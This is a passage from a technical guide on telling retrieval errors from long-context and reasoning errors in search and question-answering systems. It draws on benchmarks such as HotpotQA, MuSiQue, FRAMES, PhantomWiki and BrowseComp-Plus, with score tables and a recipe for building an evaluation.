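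At 128,000 tokens, ten of the twelve models did better when the documents were ranked than when they were shuffled, and Gemma-3-27B scored 14 points higher. Li and colleagues recommend testing in the order that the real system uses. An evaluator who shuffles the documents, as many needle tests do, would underestimate how well these models perform with ranked results.

They also tried distractors from other retrievers. For 11 of the 12 models, distractors from the dense retriever were harder than distractors from one that matches words, at least in longer inputs. Re-sorting the results by the links between articles made the distractors less harmful. With a retriever that combined both kinds of matching, re-sorting raised Llama-3.1-70B's score at 128,000 tokens from 25 to 36. In shuffled order the score rose only from 29 to 33, so a large part of the improvement probably came from moving the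 gold articles nearer to the top.

Newer models' scores fell less. On 100 of the questions, GPT-5 scored 78 with the gold articles alone and 72 at 128,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76 and 69. Li and colleagues ran these models mainly for a version of the test in which the model searches over several rounds.

### Which benchmarks require the whole text

A model that can search a file does not have to read all of it. Belcak and colleagues used seven long-input benchmarks to compare giving a model the whole text with giving it the text as a file. The model could search the file with ordinary command-line tools and read a few thousand characters at a time. They usually capped the input at 16,000 tokens. A model that approached the cap wrote itself a summary and started again from it, but most questions did not require this.

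One question required translating a sentence from Kalamang using a roughly million-character grammar of the language. The model searched the grammar for a word from the sentence, then read the 36 lines around a match.

The table gives the scores as percentages. All the selective runs had the 16,000-token cap except those for Kamradt's test, where it was 48,000.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, whole text | Opus 4.5, selective | GPT-5.6 Sol, whole text | GPT-5.6 Sol, selective |
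|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 (multiple choice on long documents) | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG (questions across several reports, cases or papers) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning across sets of documents) | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Kamradt's test | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER (recall) | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars (finding 32 marked numbers, all correct) | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
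| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

Selective reading matched or beat reading the whole text in every comparison but one, which it lost by 0.4 points. So none of the seven benchmarks requires a model to hold the whole text at once. Counting-Stars comes closest to requiring this because its 32 numbers are scattered throughout the text, but a word search can find every marker. LOONG's questions usually depend on several complete documents, and selective reading still did better.

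Two things probably exaggerate the benefit of selective reading. First, Opus 4.5's small window affects its whole-text scores on Kamradt's test, BABILong and RULER, where every text was longer than 200,000 tokens. Second, the models that read selectively wrote far more before answering. On LOONG, Opus 4.5 wrote about 200 tokens per question when it received the whole text and about 4,200 when it read selectively, so some of the gain may come from extra reasoning. On LongBench v2, it wrote about the same amount either way, and its accuracy hardly changed.

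With those cautions, the comparison works like a trimmed-input test in which the model chooses what to read. If a model misses a question when given the whole text but gets it right by reading selectively, the original failure was probably a long-context error. Probably few of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors on AA-LCR were of this kind, since its score rose only from 82% to 83% when it read selectively. The remaining errors more likely come from reasoning or grading.

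A needle test can also produce retrieval errors if the model reads only parts of the text. For example, if the model uses a word search to look for the needle and misses it, the evidence never reaches its input. The test therefore measures reading separately from retrieval only if the model receives the whole text.

Belcak and colleagues think that the perfect scores on Kamradt's test come from words that the needle shares with the question. They did not run NoLiMa. In its single-needle version, a search for "brandade" would find nothing, and the model would have to think of searching for "vegan". They also accept that some tasks may benefit from a long input. One such task might be finding the angriest of 300 complaint letters, since no search term would identify it.

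### Build a test from your own documents

Published scores are measured on other people's texts, so an evaluator who wants to know how a reader will handle a particular collection should build a test from that collection.

1. **Write the questions.** Choose about 100 facts from the documents, and include questions that need two facts from different documents. Change a name or a number in each so that the model can't answer from memory, and make the same change wherever else the fact appears.
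2. **Avoid shared words.** Xu and colleagues do this by moving between a category and an example. A planted sentence says that Alice loves the texture of salmon, and the question is who enjoys eating fish. They add similar sentences about people who like particular vegetables, so that the reader has to tell the foods apart.
3. **Check the short version.** Give the reader the evidence alone, several times, and set aside the questions it gets wrong. Their causes lie elsewhere, and they cannot reveal a long-context error.
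4. **Add real distractors.** Fill the input with the passages that the system's own retriever ranks highest, as in HaystackCraft, at several lengths up to the longest the system uses. Remove any passage that answers the question or contradicts the evidence, and confirm that the whole input fits in the model's window.
5. **Vary the layout.** Use the system's usual order, then move the evidence to the start, the middle and the end. For questions that need two facts, place them side by side in one version and far apart in another.
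6. **Include questions with no answer.** Take some of the same inputs and remove the evidence. Run everything with the system's usual prompt and again without any instruction to decline. If the reader finds the evidence only with the looser prompt, the usual prompt makes it too cautious.
7. **Compare whole rows and columns.** With 20 questions in one cell of the grid, a score of 90% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. A difference between two neighbouring cells means little, but a steady fall across all the lengths is informative.

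## Use multi-hop question-answering tests

Multi-hop question sets suit this diagnosis because they label the evidence behind each answer, often step by step. For example, MuSiQue splits the question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" into three steps: Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. It also includes the paragraph that supports each step.

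If a system answers "euro", a test set with only questions and answers would show only that the answer is wrong. With MuSiQue's labels, an evaluator can check which of the three paragraphs reached the reader. If all three did, the evaluator can ask the reader about each step separately. A reader that places Belfast in the Republic of Ireland has failed at the second step. If it gets every step right but still answers "euro", it has trouble combining them.

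HotpotQA marks the sentences that support each answer. According to *ConRAG* (2026), 2WikiMultiHopQA lists the evidence as triples, which for Luahoko would include "Tonga, continent, Oceania". Pothuru and colleagues point out that these labels locate the evidence but do not show which step caused a wrong answer.

### Ten supplied paragraphs or all of Wikipedia

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 questions from crowd workers. Each worker saw two related Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the supporting sentences. Most are bridge questions, in which the reader needs one fact to find the next. For example, to find out which team the best player of a 2015 basketball tournament plays for, a reader must first learn that the player was Buddy Hield. The rest are comparison questions, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played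 for more NBA teams.

The dataset has two settings. In the first, the reader gets ten paragraphs, made up of the two gold ones and eight distractors from a word-matching search. In the second, the system searches the opening paragraphs of more than five million Wikipedia articles, and the reader gets the top ten. Yang and colleagues ran the same 2018 model in both settings, and also on the gold evidence alone:

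| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the marked sentences | 67.0 |
| The two gold paragraphs | 63.6 |
| The two gold paragraphs and eight distractors | 58.3 |
| Top ten paragraphs from a search of Wikipedia | 34.4 |

The eight distractors lowered the score by 5 points, and having to search lowered it by another 24. The last two rows are a fair comparison because both inputs contain ten paragraphs and the distractors come from the same kind of search. The supplied paragraphs are therefore close to a repaired version of the search results.

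Almost all of the search loss was on bridge questions, whose F1 dropped from 59.1 to 30.4, while comparison questions dropped only from 55.1 to 50.7. Yang and colleagues explain that a comparison question usually names both things it compares, so a search can find them. A bridge question omits the name that links its parts, such as "Hield", or "Tonga" in the Luahoko question.

The gap between 63.6 and a perfect score overstates the reading problem because Yang and colleagues kept only test questions that their own models had failed to answer confidently from the supplied paragraphs. Retrieval was about as hard for the questions they left out, so this selection increased the share of errors that came from reading.

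HotpotQA is also a weak test of long-context errors, because ten opening paragraphs total only about a thousand tokens. HaystackCraft's padded inputs test for these errors far better. Many current papers use a much easier search than the original HotpotQA search. *QueryFlow* (2026), for example, searches only the supporting and distractor documents of 1,000 selected HotpotQA questions. That is at most 10,000 paragraphs, 500 times fewer than in the full setting, so a good result there doesn't show that the retriever could find the same evidence in all of Wikipedia.

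The MULTIHOP-RAG comparison by Banerjee and colleagues is a looser version of the same contrast.

### Questions that do not need both paragraphs

A correct answer on HotpotQA does not prove that the reader used both supporting paragraphs. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects. The reader is meant to find that the reserve protects the bonobo, then find that the bonobo was formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten supplied paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can ignore the reserve and return the only former name given.

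Questions like this distort a diagnosis. If the search misses the paragraph on the reserve and the reader still answers correctly, an evaluator might credit the reader's memory when the reader only picked something of the type the question asked for.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) measured how common the problem is in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*. They built a model that reads each paragraph separately and returns the answer from the paragraph most likely to contain one. It cannot combine two paragraphs, yet it reached an F1 of 67.1 with the ten supplied paragraphs. The best published system at the time scored 69.8, on a different set of questions. Min and colleagues also cut each question to five words starting from the question word, which reduces the bonobo question to "What is the former name". The model still scored 52.1.

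People can take the same shortcuts. Graduate students scored 87.4 on 200 bridge questions with all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82.1 without one of the gold paragraphs. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

| What the question needs | Share |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because no distractor offers a rival of the right type | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26% |
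| One paragraph, because it was never a multi-hop question | 8% |
| Unclear, because the label is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

Comparison questions hold up better. On the 45% that clearly need both paragraphs, the single-paragraph model did little better than chance.

Replacing distractors with harder ones can introduce new shortcuts. When Min and colleagues picked the paragraphs most likely to fool their model, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 after they retrained it on distractors of the same kind.

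A larger search returns more distractors but also misses some evidence. With 500 paragraphs from a Wikipedia search, the model scored 39.1. Adding the two gold paragraphs raised its score to 53.1, so missing evidence accounted for 14 points. The score was still 14 points lower than with only eight distractors. This remaining gap cannot be a long-context error, because the model read only one paragraph at a time. The extra paragraphs gave it more plausible wrong answers to choose from.

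### Finding both facts without connecting them

A model can also find both gold paragraphs and still not connect them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, give the example of a question about a country that became independent when the cold war began. A model might find the only sentence that mentions the cold war and, separately, the only one that gives a country's date of independence. It would then answer "India" and cite both sentences without checking that the years match. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning, and they test for it in three steps:

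1. Remove one gold paragraph, ask the question, and record the answer and the model's confidence in it.
2. Put that paragraph back, remove the other one, and ask again.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers. If it is correct, the model did not need to see the two paragraphs together.

With more than two gold paragraphs, the test covers every way of splitting them into two groups. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split n paragraphs, so a four-hop question has seven splits to test. A question counts as open to disconnected reasoning if any of these seven tests, or however many the question needs, produces the right answer.

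XLNet, a strong model of the time, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, and by this test, shortcuts could explain all but 17.5 points of it. A much simpler model from 2018 had about as many points that shortcuts could not explain, so most of the apparent progress between the two models came from better shortcuts.

The 17.5 figure is probably an underestimate. A model that already knows the cold war began in 1947 can connect the two facts properly even after the test removes one of them, and Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test penalises such a model unfairly. This objection matters more for today's models, which know far more. For attributing errors, though, it is less important whether a reader uses a shortcut or memory. If it can answer correctly without a gold paragraph either way, a search that misses that paragraph will not cause an error. An evaluator can run every question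 with each gold paragraph withheld in turn, and keep only the questions the reader then fails.

### How MuSiQue closes off shortcuts

The same four researchers later designed MuSiQue to make shortcuts fail. They reason that, as with a search that must find several facts, a model that gets each step right with probability p answers a k-step question correctly with probability pᵏ. A shortcut that jumps straight to the last step works with probability r, however many steps there are. On four-step questions, a shortcut that works half the time would beat a model that gets 80% of single steps right. A good multi-hop question set therefore needs r to be smaller than pᵏ.

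They built the questions from the bottom up:

1. They collected single-step questions, with their answers and paragraphs, from five existing datasets.
2. They joined two questions when the answer to the first was a name that appeared in the second. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" leads to Sam Nujoma, and a second question asks who succeeded Nujoma.
3. They gave the first question to trained models without any documents, and discarded it if the models mostly got it right.
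4. They hid the linking name in the second question, so that it asked only who succeeded some unnamed person. They discarded the question if the models could still answer it from its gold paragraph and nine distractors.
5. They chained the surviving pairs into questions with two to four steps, and crowd workers wrote each chain as one natural question.
6. They added distractors until each question had 20 paragraphs.

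The fourth step discarded nearly three-quarters of the second questions. In the last step, when the researchers drew distractors from all of Wikipedia, a model given the paragraphs but not the question could identify the gold ones with an F1 of 66. They therefore drew the distractors from the gold paragraphs of other questions, and the model's F1 fell to zero.

The table shows answer F1 scores for deliberately weakened models on three datasets, after training on the same number of questions from each.

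| Who answers | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| A model that uses only one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| A model that sees the question but no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| A model that sees the paragraphs but no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| A model that never sees all the gold paragraphs together | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a model gets half the marks without seeing the question. Shortcuts are much harder to use on MuSiQue, but not impossible. Its filters used models from 2021 or earlier, so a stronger reader model will probably find shortcuts that those models missed.

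Scores that stay flat as questions require more steps can be another sign of shortcuts. A model that worked through MuSiQue questions one step at a time scored 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step and 28.1 on four-step, roughly the decline that the calculation predicts. A model that answered in one go scored about 42 whatever the number of steps, which looks more like a shortcut with a fixed success rate. This is only a plausible guess, because *MuSiQue* doesn't explain the flat scores. A very strong model could also have flat scores because it gets nearly everything right.

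The stored steps also let an evaluator test planning separately from reading. The step-by-step model had to split the question into steps itself. Giving it the correct steps instead raised its answer score by 9.4 points, so bad planning accounted for about a third of its 28-point gap to human performance.

### Pairs that test whether a reader notices missing evidence

MuSiQue also provides a second version of each question that the reader cannot answer from the text. To make it, the researchers picked one step at random and rebuilt the 20 paragraphs so that the answer to that step appeared in none of them. The question stayed the same. In effect, each pair simulates a retrieval error at a known step, and comparing a reader's two responses shows how it would handle one:

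| Intact version | Version with a step missing | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Declines | The reader uses the evidence and notices the gap |
| Correct | Same correct answer | Memory or a shortcut supplied the answer |
| Correct | Wrong answer | The reader guesses when the search fails |
| Declines | Declines | The reader is too cautious, or did not find the evidence |
| Wrong | Anything | The reader fails even with complete evidence |

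The second row identifies the questions to exclude before counting retrieval errors. The third identifies questions on which a search failure would mislead a user.

A model earns its answer score on a pair only if it correctly judges one version answerable and the other not, so a model that always answers or always declines gets zero. Under this rule, the one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3. The strongest multi-hop model's score fell from 52.3 to 34.8 because it often failed to notice that information was missing.

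The missing-step versions differ somewhat from real search failures. If the missing answer is "Belfast", no paragraph can contain that name, so the paragraph that places Belfast in Northern Ireland probably has to be removed too. A real search would more often miss only one of the two paragraphs. The labels also contain some mistakes. One of the researchers read 50 of the contexts and agreed with the label on 45. The labels are still more reliable than the automatic rater that rejected more than half of MuSiQue's answerable contexts.

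### FRAMES: no documents, some documents, all documents

The questions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue mostly require looking up facts. Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024) introduced FRAMES in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*. Each of its 824 questions requires 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles and often further work. For one question, the reader must add five years to the founding date of North America's largest country and give the result in Roman numerals. The researchers first tried having a language model write the questions, but it hallucinated more than 30% of the questions or answers. They then hired people to write the questions and list the articles needed for each.

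They compared the accuracy of two Google models from 2024 on four inputs:

| Input | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 40.8% | 26.3% |
| Top 2 articles from a word-matching search | 45.2% | 28.8% |
| Top 4 articles from the same search | 47.4% | 31.5% |
| All the needed articles | 72.9% | 66.5% |

The first row shows that most of Pro's advantage over Flash with the search results came from what it already knew. Pro led by 16 points with four retrieved articles, but it already led by 14.5 points with no documents. With every needed article in the input, its lead shrank to 6.4 points.

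Xia gives a formula that takes this into account. If S is the score on each input, the share of the possible gain that a search delivers is

(S with search results − S with no documents) / (S with all the evidence − S with no documents)

For the top four articles, this gives 6.6 / 32.1 = 21% for Pro and 5.2 / 40.2 = 13% for Flash. These low figures are expected because the search found only 15% of the needed articles. The formula works only if the evidence raises the score, and the result can exceed 100% because the evidence-only score is not a strict upper limit. When Krishna and colleagues let Pro search over several rounds, its accuracy rose to 66%, which is 79% of the possible gain.

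Even with all the needed articles, Pro got 27% of the questions wrong. About 80% of those errors involved arithmetic, tables or a final conversion such as the one to Roman numerals, and Krishna and colleagues attribute them to gaps in reasoning. That is probably right for many of them, but some may be long-context errors, in which Pro overlooked a figure in a long article. The input consisted of whole articles, and Krishna and colleagues reported no results with documents for three smaller models because those models could not take in enough text. To tell reasoning errors from long-context errors, an evaluator would need a short version of each input. This would mean marking the needed passages by hand, because FRAMES labels only the articles.

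### Answers the reader already knows

Wikipedia is in the training data of nearly every model, so memory affects all these sets. The simplest remedy is to subtract the closed-book score, as Xia's formula does. This requires only one extra run, but it corrects only the overall score and does not show which answers came from memory. An evaluator who needs to identify those answers has several options, all of which take more work.

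In **closed-book filtering**, the evaluator asks the reader every question without documents and removes those it gets right. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) did this for a set of chemistry questions in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*. The main drawback is that it can remove many questions, about 336 of the 824 in FRAMES for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The remaining questions also depend on the model, so scores are not comparable if each reader has its own filtered set. Readers can instead share the questions that none of them knew, but that set gets smaller with every reader added. The filter also doesn't remove questions for which the reader remembers some of the facts but not the answer.

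**Recent documents.** A model can't have memorized the answers to questions about events after its training. But people have to write and check these questions, and the set goes out of date as soon as a newer model trains on the same pages. Answers can also change. When Krishna and colleagues rechecked FRAMES after three months, 5.5% of the answers were no longer true. A new copy of an old source helps less, because most of the facts in a 2025 copy of Wikipedia were already there years earlier.

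Anyone who changes names or dates in real documents, as in some needle tests, also has to find every other passage that the change affects. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025, which would also require changing Beethoven's article because it may mention that the two could have met.

PhantomWiki can generate a new fictional world for each evaluation, so models can't answer from memory. The program invents a population with family trees, friendships, jobs and hobbies, and writes an article of about 160 tokens on each person. It then creates questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?" and works out the answers by logic from the same facts. It generated a world of a million people in under four hours.

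The evaluator can vary the number of people and the number of reasoning steps independently. Gong and colleagues tested worlds of different sizes, with 500 questions in each. The table gives F1 scores with a prompt that showed worked examples:

| Model and input | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all articles | 50.7 | 41.0 | Too long |
| GPT-4o, top 4 articles from a dense retriever | 14.1 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
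| Llama-3.3-70B, all articles | 48.4 | 26.0 | Too long |
| Llama-3.3-70B, top 4 articles from a dense retriever | 20.0 | 11.5 | 8.7 |

When the input included every article, scores fell by about 10 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Llama as the world grew from 50 to 500 people, mainly because the input was longer and contained many similar articles. In the smallest world, scores were 28 to 37 points lower with only the top four articles than with all of them, mainly because evidence was missing. Retrieving four articles once can't supply the chain of people that a long question needs, and scores with retrieval were near zero on questions with five or more steps. With every article in a small world, models were nearly perfect on the easiest questions and got steadily worse as the steps increased, which suggests that those errors came from reasoning.

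The articles are less realistic than real text because they consist of stock sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching". These share words with the questions, so a word search finds the articles more easily than it would find real text. Gong and colleagues tried having a language model write more natural articles, but it introduced factual errors. Because every article has the same form, the test also contains unusually strong distractors. Larger worlds can also make the questions harder. With about 600 hobbies and 5,000 people, about eight people share each hobby, so a question that begins from "the person whose hobby is birdwatching" may have eight starting points. Part of the decline in the largest world may therefore come from harder questions rather than from search or length.

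### Newer sets with finer labels

The chemistry questions that Astaraki and colleagues used come from ChemKGMultiHopQA, a 2025 set of 1,186 questions with one to four steps and a gold passage for each step. The passages average 188 tokens, so the complete evidence for a four-step question is about 750 tokens. If a reader fails with that input, length is almost certainly not the cause. Its score there is not a ceiling, however, because Astaraki and colleagues found that models scored up to 25.6 points higher when they searched step by step than when they received all the gold passages at once. Experts have verified only part of the graph of facts behind the questions, so some labels may be wrong.

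*M³-VQA* (2026) is a set of multi-hop questions about images, with Wikipedia evidence at three levels of detail. Models averaged 49.9% accuracy when given the exact sentences they needed. Accuracy was 4.8 points lower when they were given the sections containing those sentences instead, and 15.2 points lower when they were given only the names of the things the question was about. Without even the names, accuracy fell another 10.2 points, to about 25%.

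Each step adds one kind of help, so the differences between steps give a rough breakdown of the errors. Failing to identify what was in the picture lowered scores by about 10 points, not knowing the facts by another 10, and having to find the right sentence within a section by about 5. As with repaired and trimmed inputs, adding the help in a different order might give a different split. The largest loss remained after all this help, since even the best model scored only 58.7% when given the exact sentences.

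### Which cause each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What it mainly isolates | What can still confuse the result |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: gold paragraphs alone, then with eight distractors | Distraction in a short input | Shortcuts that need only one paragraph |
| HotpotQA: ten supplied paragraphs, then a search of Wikipedia | Retrieval errors | Memory, and a smaller search pool in many recent papers |
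| HotpotQA or MuSiQue: all gold paragraphs, then one withheld | Whether the reader needs that paragraph | A right answer may come from memory or a shortcut |
| MuSiQue: intact and missing-step versions | Whether the reader notices missing evidence | The change may remove more than one needed paragraph |
| MuSiQue: the model's own steps, then the correct ones | Planning errors | Mistakes in the stored steps |
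| FRAMES: no documents, then all needed articles | What the documents add to memory | Errors in reading whole articles |
| FRAMES: retrieved articles, then all needed articles | Retrieval errors | The inputs differ in length as well as completeness |
| PhantomWiki: all articles in a small world, then in a larger one | Long-context errors, including those from similar articles | Larger worlds can make the questions harder |
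| PhantomWiki: few steps, then many, in a small world with all articles | Reasoning errors | Questions with more steps also need more of the text |
| M³-VQA: names, then sections, then sentences | Missing facts, then locating failures within a section | The order of the additions |

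## Find the fault when a system searches several times

In a search agent, a language model writes a query, reads the results, and decides what to look up next, repeating this until it answers. This suits questions like the one about Luahoko, because the model can first find that the island is in Tonga and then look up which continent Tonga is in.

Searching several times also makes errors harder to trace, because a misreading in one round can produce a bad query in the next. Suppose the first search returns the Luahoko passage among many others, including one on the Tonga people of Zambia. The model confuses the two, concludes that Luahoko is in Zambia, and searches for Zambia's continent. The retriever returns accurate passages about Zambia, and the model answers "Africa". No passage on the continent of Tonga reached the model, so a coverage check records a retrieval error. But the retriever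 returned relevant passages for the query it received. If the model would have read the Luahoko passage correctly in a short input, the fault began as a long-context error.

A retrieval error can also look like a long-context error. If the first search misses the Luahoko passage, the model may guess a country and collect text about it for ten rounds. The wrong answer then looks like a failure to read the long input.

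### Mistakes that the model carries forward

Li and colleagues recorded a case like this with Gemma-3-12B, a 2025 Google model. The question asked which body of water is near the place where John Dury died. Dury was born in Edinburgh, but the model misread the article about him and noted that he died there. It then rewrote the question to ask about water near Edinburgh and answered "the Firth of Forth". The model still had the article in its input in the second round but repeated the mistake, so the wrong note affected more than the query.

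In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) measured the effect of an earlier mistake separately from search. They collected wrong answers that four open-weight models had given closed-book, then asked the same questions with passages that contained the right answer. They asked each question with and without the model's wrong answer earlier in the conversation, keeping the passages identical. One of the models, Nemotron-3-Nano, scored 16.1 points lower when the old answer was stated confidently.

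Query wording also matters. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) added GPT-OSS-20B's current reasoning to each query it wrote, without changing the retriever. The share of evidence documents found rose from 42.9% to 47.8%, and accuracy rose from 32.9% to 36.1%. The retriever could therefore find some of the missing evidence, but the original queries were too vague. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also get substantially different scores with the same search tool, and *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) points to a related difference in how they search. Both sometimes search on a hunch, but they respond differently when it turns out to be weak or wrong.

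### More rounds or a longer input

HaystackCraft, the benchmark by Li and colleagues that surrounds the gold articles with search results, also has a multi-round version. In each round, the model summarises what it has found and rewrites the question, and the rewritten question determines the next round's distractors. As in the single-round version, the gold articles are always in the input.

Li and colleagues ran eight models on 100 questions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 when the distractors came from a dense retriever. In the last column, the model could stop after one, two or three rounds.

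| Model | 1 round, no distractors | 1 round, 128K tokens | 3 rounds, no distractors | 3 rounds, 128K tokens | Up to 3 rounds, 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78 | 72 | 71 | 65 | 73 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80 | 70 | 40 | 38 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76 | 69 | 67 | 51 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75 | 63 | 70 | 63 | 65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 56 | 49 | 42 | 54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67 | 48 | 40 | 24 | 50 |
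| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 61 | 36 | 26 | 27 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 30 | 37 | 26 | 25 |

Six of the eight models did worse with two extra rounds and no distractors than with 128,000 tokens of distractors in a single round, although the difference was about a point or less for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 7 points with the distractors alone, 9 with the extra rounds alone, and 24 with both. The two problems seem to make each other worse, though differences of a few points mean little with 100 questions.

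The third column is the most informative because its inputs contained only the gold articles, so neither the search nor the length can explain the losses. Much of the loss probably came from rewriting the questions, because each later round showed the model its new question instead of the original. GPT-5 mini was asked for a band member's country of citizenship. By the last round it had changed this to ask whether the musician David DeFeis was a US citizen, and it answered "Yes". It turned another question into a choice between two dates and answered "A". GPT-5 added "on what date" to a question and answered "15 November 1889", which lost marks because the reference was "1889".

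Li and colleagues advise using larger inputs rather than more rounds. This is sound advice for a system that overwrites its question, but too strong as a general rule. Extra rounds could not help in this test because all the evidence was there from the start. When the first search misses evidence, more rounds can help a great deal, as they did for Gemini 1.5 Pro on FRAMES. A system that always shows the original question should also avoid some of the loss.

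### Swap the retriever or the agent

To find out which part of a search agent is at fault, an evaluator has to change one part and keep the others fixed. That is difficult on the live web, where results change from day to day. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 hard questions, so anyone can combine any retriever with any agent.

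The questions came from BrowseComp, an earlier set of 1,266 that require persistent web searching. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked for web pages that supported every clue. They dropped 124 questions for which o3 failed to provide evidence, 137 because they could not download every page, and 175 after people checked the evidence, mostly because the documents did not fully support the answer. The remaining questions have an average of 6.1 evidence documents each, 2.9 of which contain the answer. Chen and colleagues call the documents that contain the answer "gold documents", but "answer documents" avoids confusion with the gold evidence as a whole. To make searching hard, they added pages that Google returned for parts of each question.

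GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, scored as follows:

| What GPT-4.1 could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BM25, a keyword search | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a strong dense retriever | 35.4% |
| The same retriever, plus a tool that opens whole documents | 43.6% |
| All the evidence documents, with no search | 93.5% |

The first two rows differ only in the retriever, so a better one was worth 21 points. The jump to 93.5% is much harder to interpret. It is tempting to attribute all 58 points to retrieval, but several things change at once:

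- The model receives every evidence document. With the dense retriever, it had found 37% of them on average.
- It receives whole documents. A search showed only the first 512 tokens of five documents, and for 13.5% of the questions the answer did not appear in the first 512 tokens of any answer document. The tool that opens documents recovered 8 points.
- It no longer has to decide what to search for or when to stop.
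- The distractors disappear.

However, the input does not get shorter. If evidence documents are as long as the average document in the collection, six of them total about 49,000 tokens, roughly twice what GPT-4.1's searches could have returned. GPT-4.1's high score is therefore good evidence that it can handle long inputs that contain no distractors. Qwen3-32B ran out of context space on 50 of the questions.

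The filtering also affects the last row. Chen and colleagues kept only questions whose documents people had judged sufficient, which raises the evidence-only score. Questions whose evidence was hard to find were more likely to drop out, so evidence for the remaining questions is probably easier to find than for the original set.

Swapping the agent showed that errors can also come from searching too little, which is a fault of neither the retriever nor the reader. With the dense retriever, Qwen3-32B scored 10.4%, but it scored 83.3% when given the evidence. It searched less than once per question on average, while GPT-5 searched about 22 times and scored 70.1%. A coverage check would record most of Qwen3-32B's errors as retrieval errors, but a better retriever would do little to fix them because the model rarely searches.

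### Results for 2026 systems

Newer agents score much higher, but the same kind of swap still changes their results. Lu and colleagues compared retrievers and evidence-only inputs. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the retriever with ordinary command-line tools that search the files directly. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) changed the harness, the software that runs the model's searches and decides how much of each result the model sees. The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus. The studies used different settings and graders, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

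| Agent | What changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Keyword search to dense retriever | 45.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Dense retriever to all evidence supplied | 38.6% | 93.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Dense retriever to all evidence supplied | 38.1% | 94.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Dense retriever to command-line search | 69.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Long search results to short ones | 84.7% | 91.5% |

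The last two rows show how closely searching and reading depend on each other. With a new search tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did better on questions for which the retriever had already returned some or all of the answer documents, apparently because the model could now pick out exact lines. A coverage check would count the original failures as reader errors, even though changing the search tool fixed them.

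Both harnesses used the same dense retriever and passage index for GPT-5.4, but one returned about 26,000 tokens per search and the other about 3,700. With the shorter results, the model searched 12.1 times per question instead of 4.5 and found 89.6% of the evidence documents instead of 81.5%. The shorter results probably left room for more searches, so giving the model less to read improved retrieval.

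Vuong and colleagues also added one component at a time for Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model trained for searching. The model scored only 4.6% without tools, so its memory contributes little. It scored 62.6% with a dense retriever, 70.8% after adding a reranker that also cut each passage down to a snippet, and 80.1% when the harness also removed repeated snippets and let the model expand useful ones. They added the components in only one order, so the gains of 8 and 9 points from the last two steps might differ in another order.

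With the full *CORE* harness, GPT-5.4 reached 94.9% on BrowseComp-Plus, leaving only 42 wrong answers to diagnose. The benchmark is therefore almost too easy to use for diagnosing the strongest agents. The same system scored 51.3% on another set, with 232 questions and about 6 million Wikipedia articles.

### Documents found but never used

A search agent can see a document in its results and never open it. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) gives an example in which the right answer was the mosque Taj-ul-Masajid. Three of the four gold pages appeared in the search results, but the agent opened a list of the largest mosques instead and answered "Faisal Mosque". The error was in choosing which page to open, rather than in searching or reading, because the evidence was in the results but not in the model's input.

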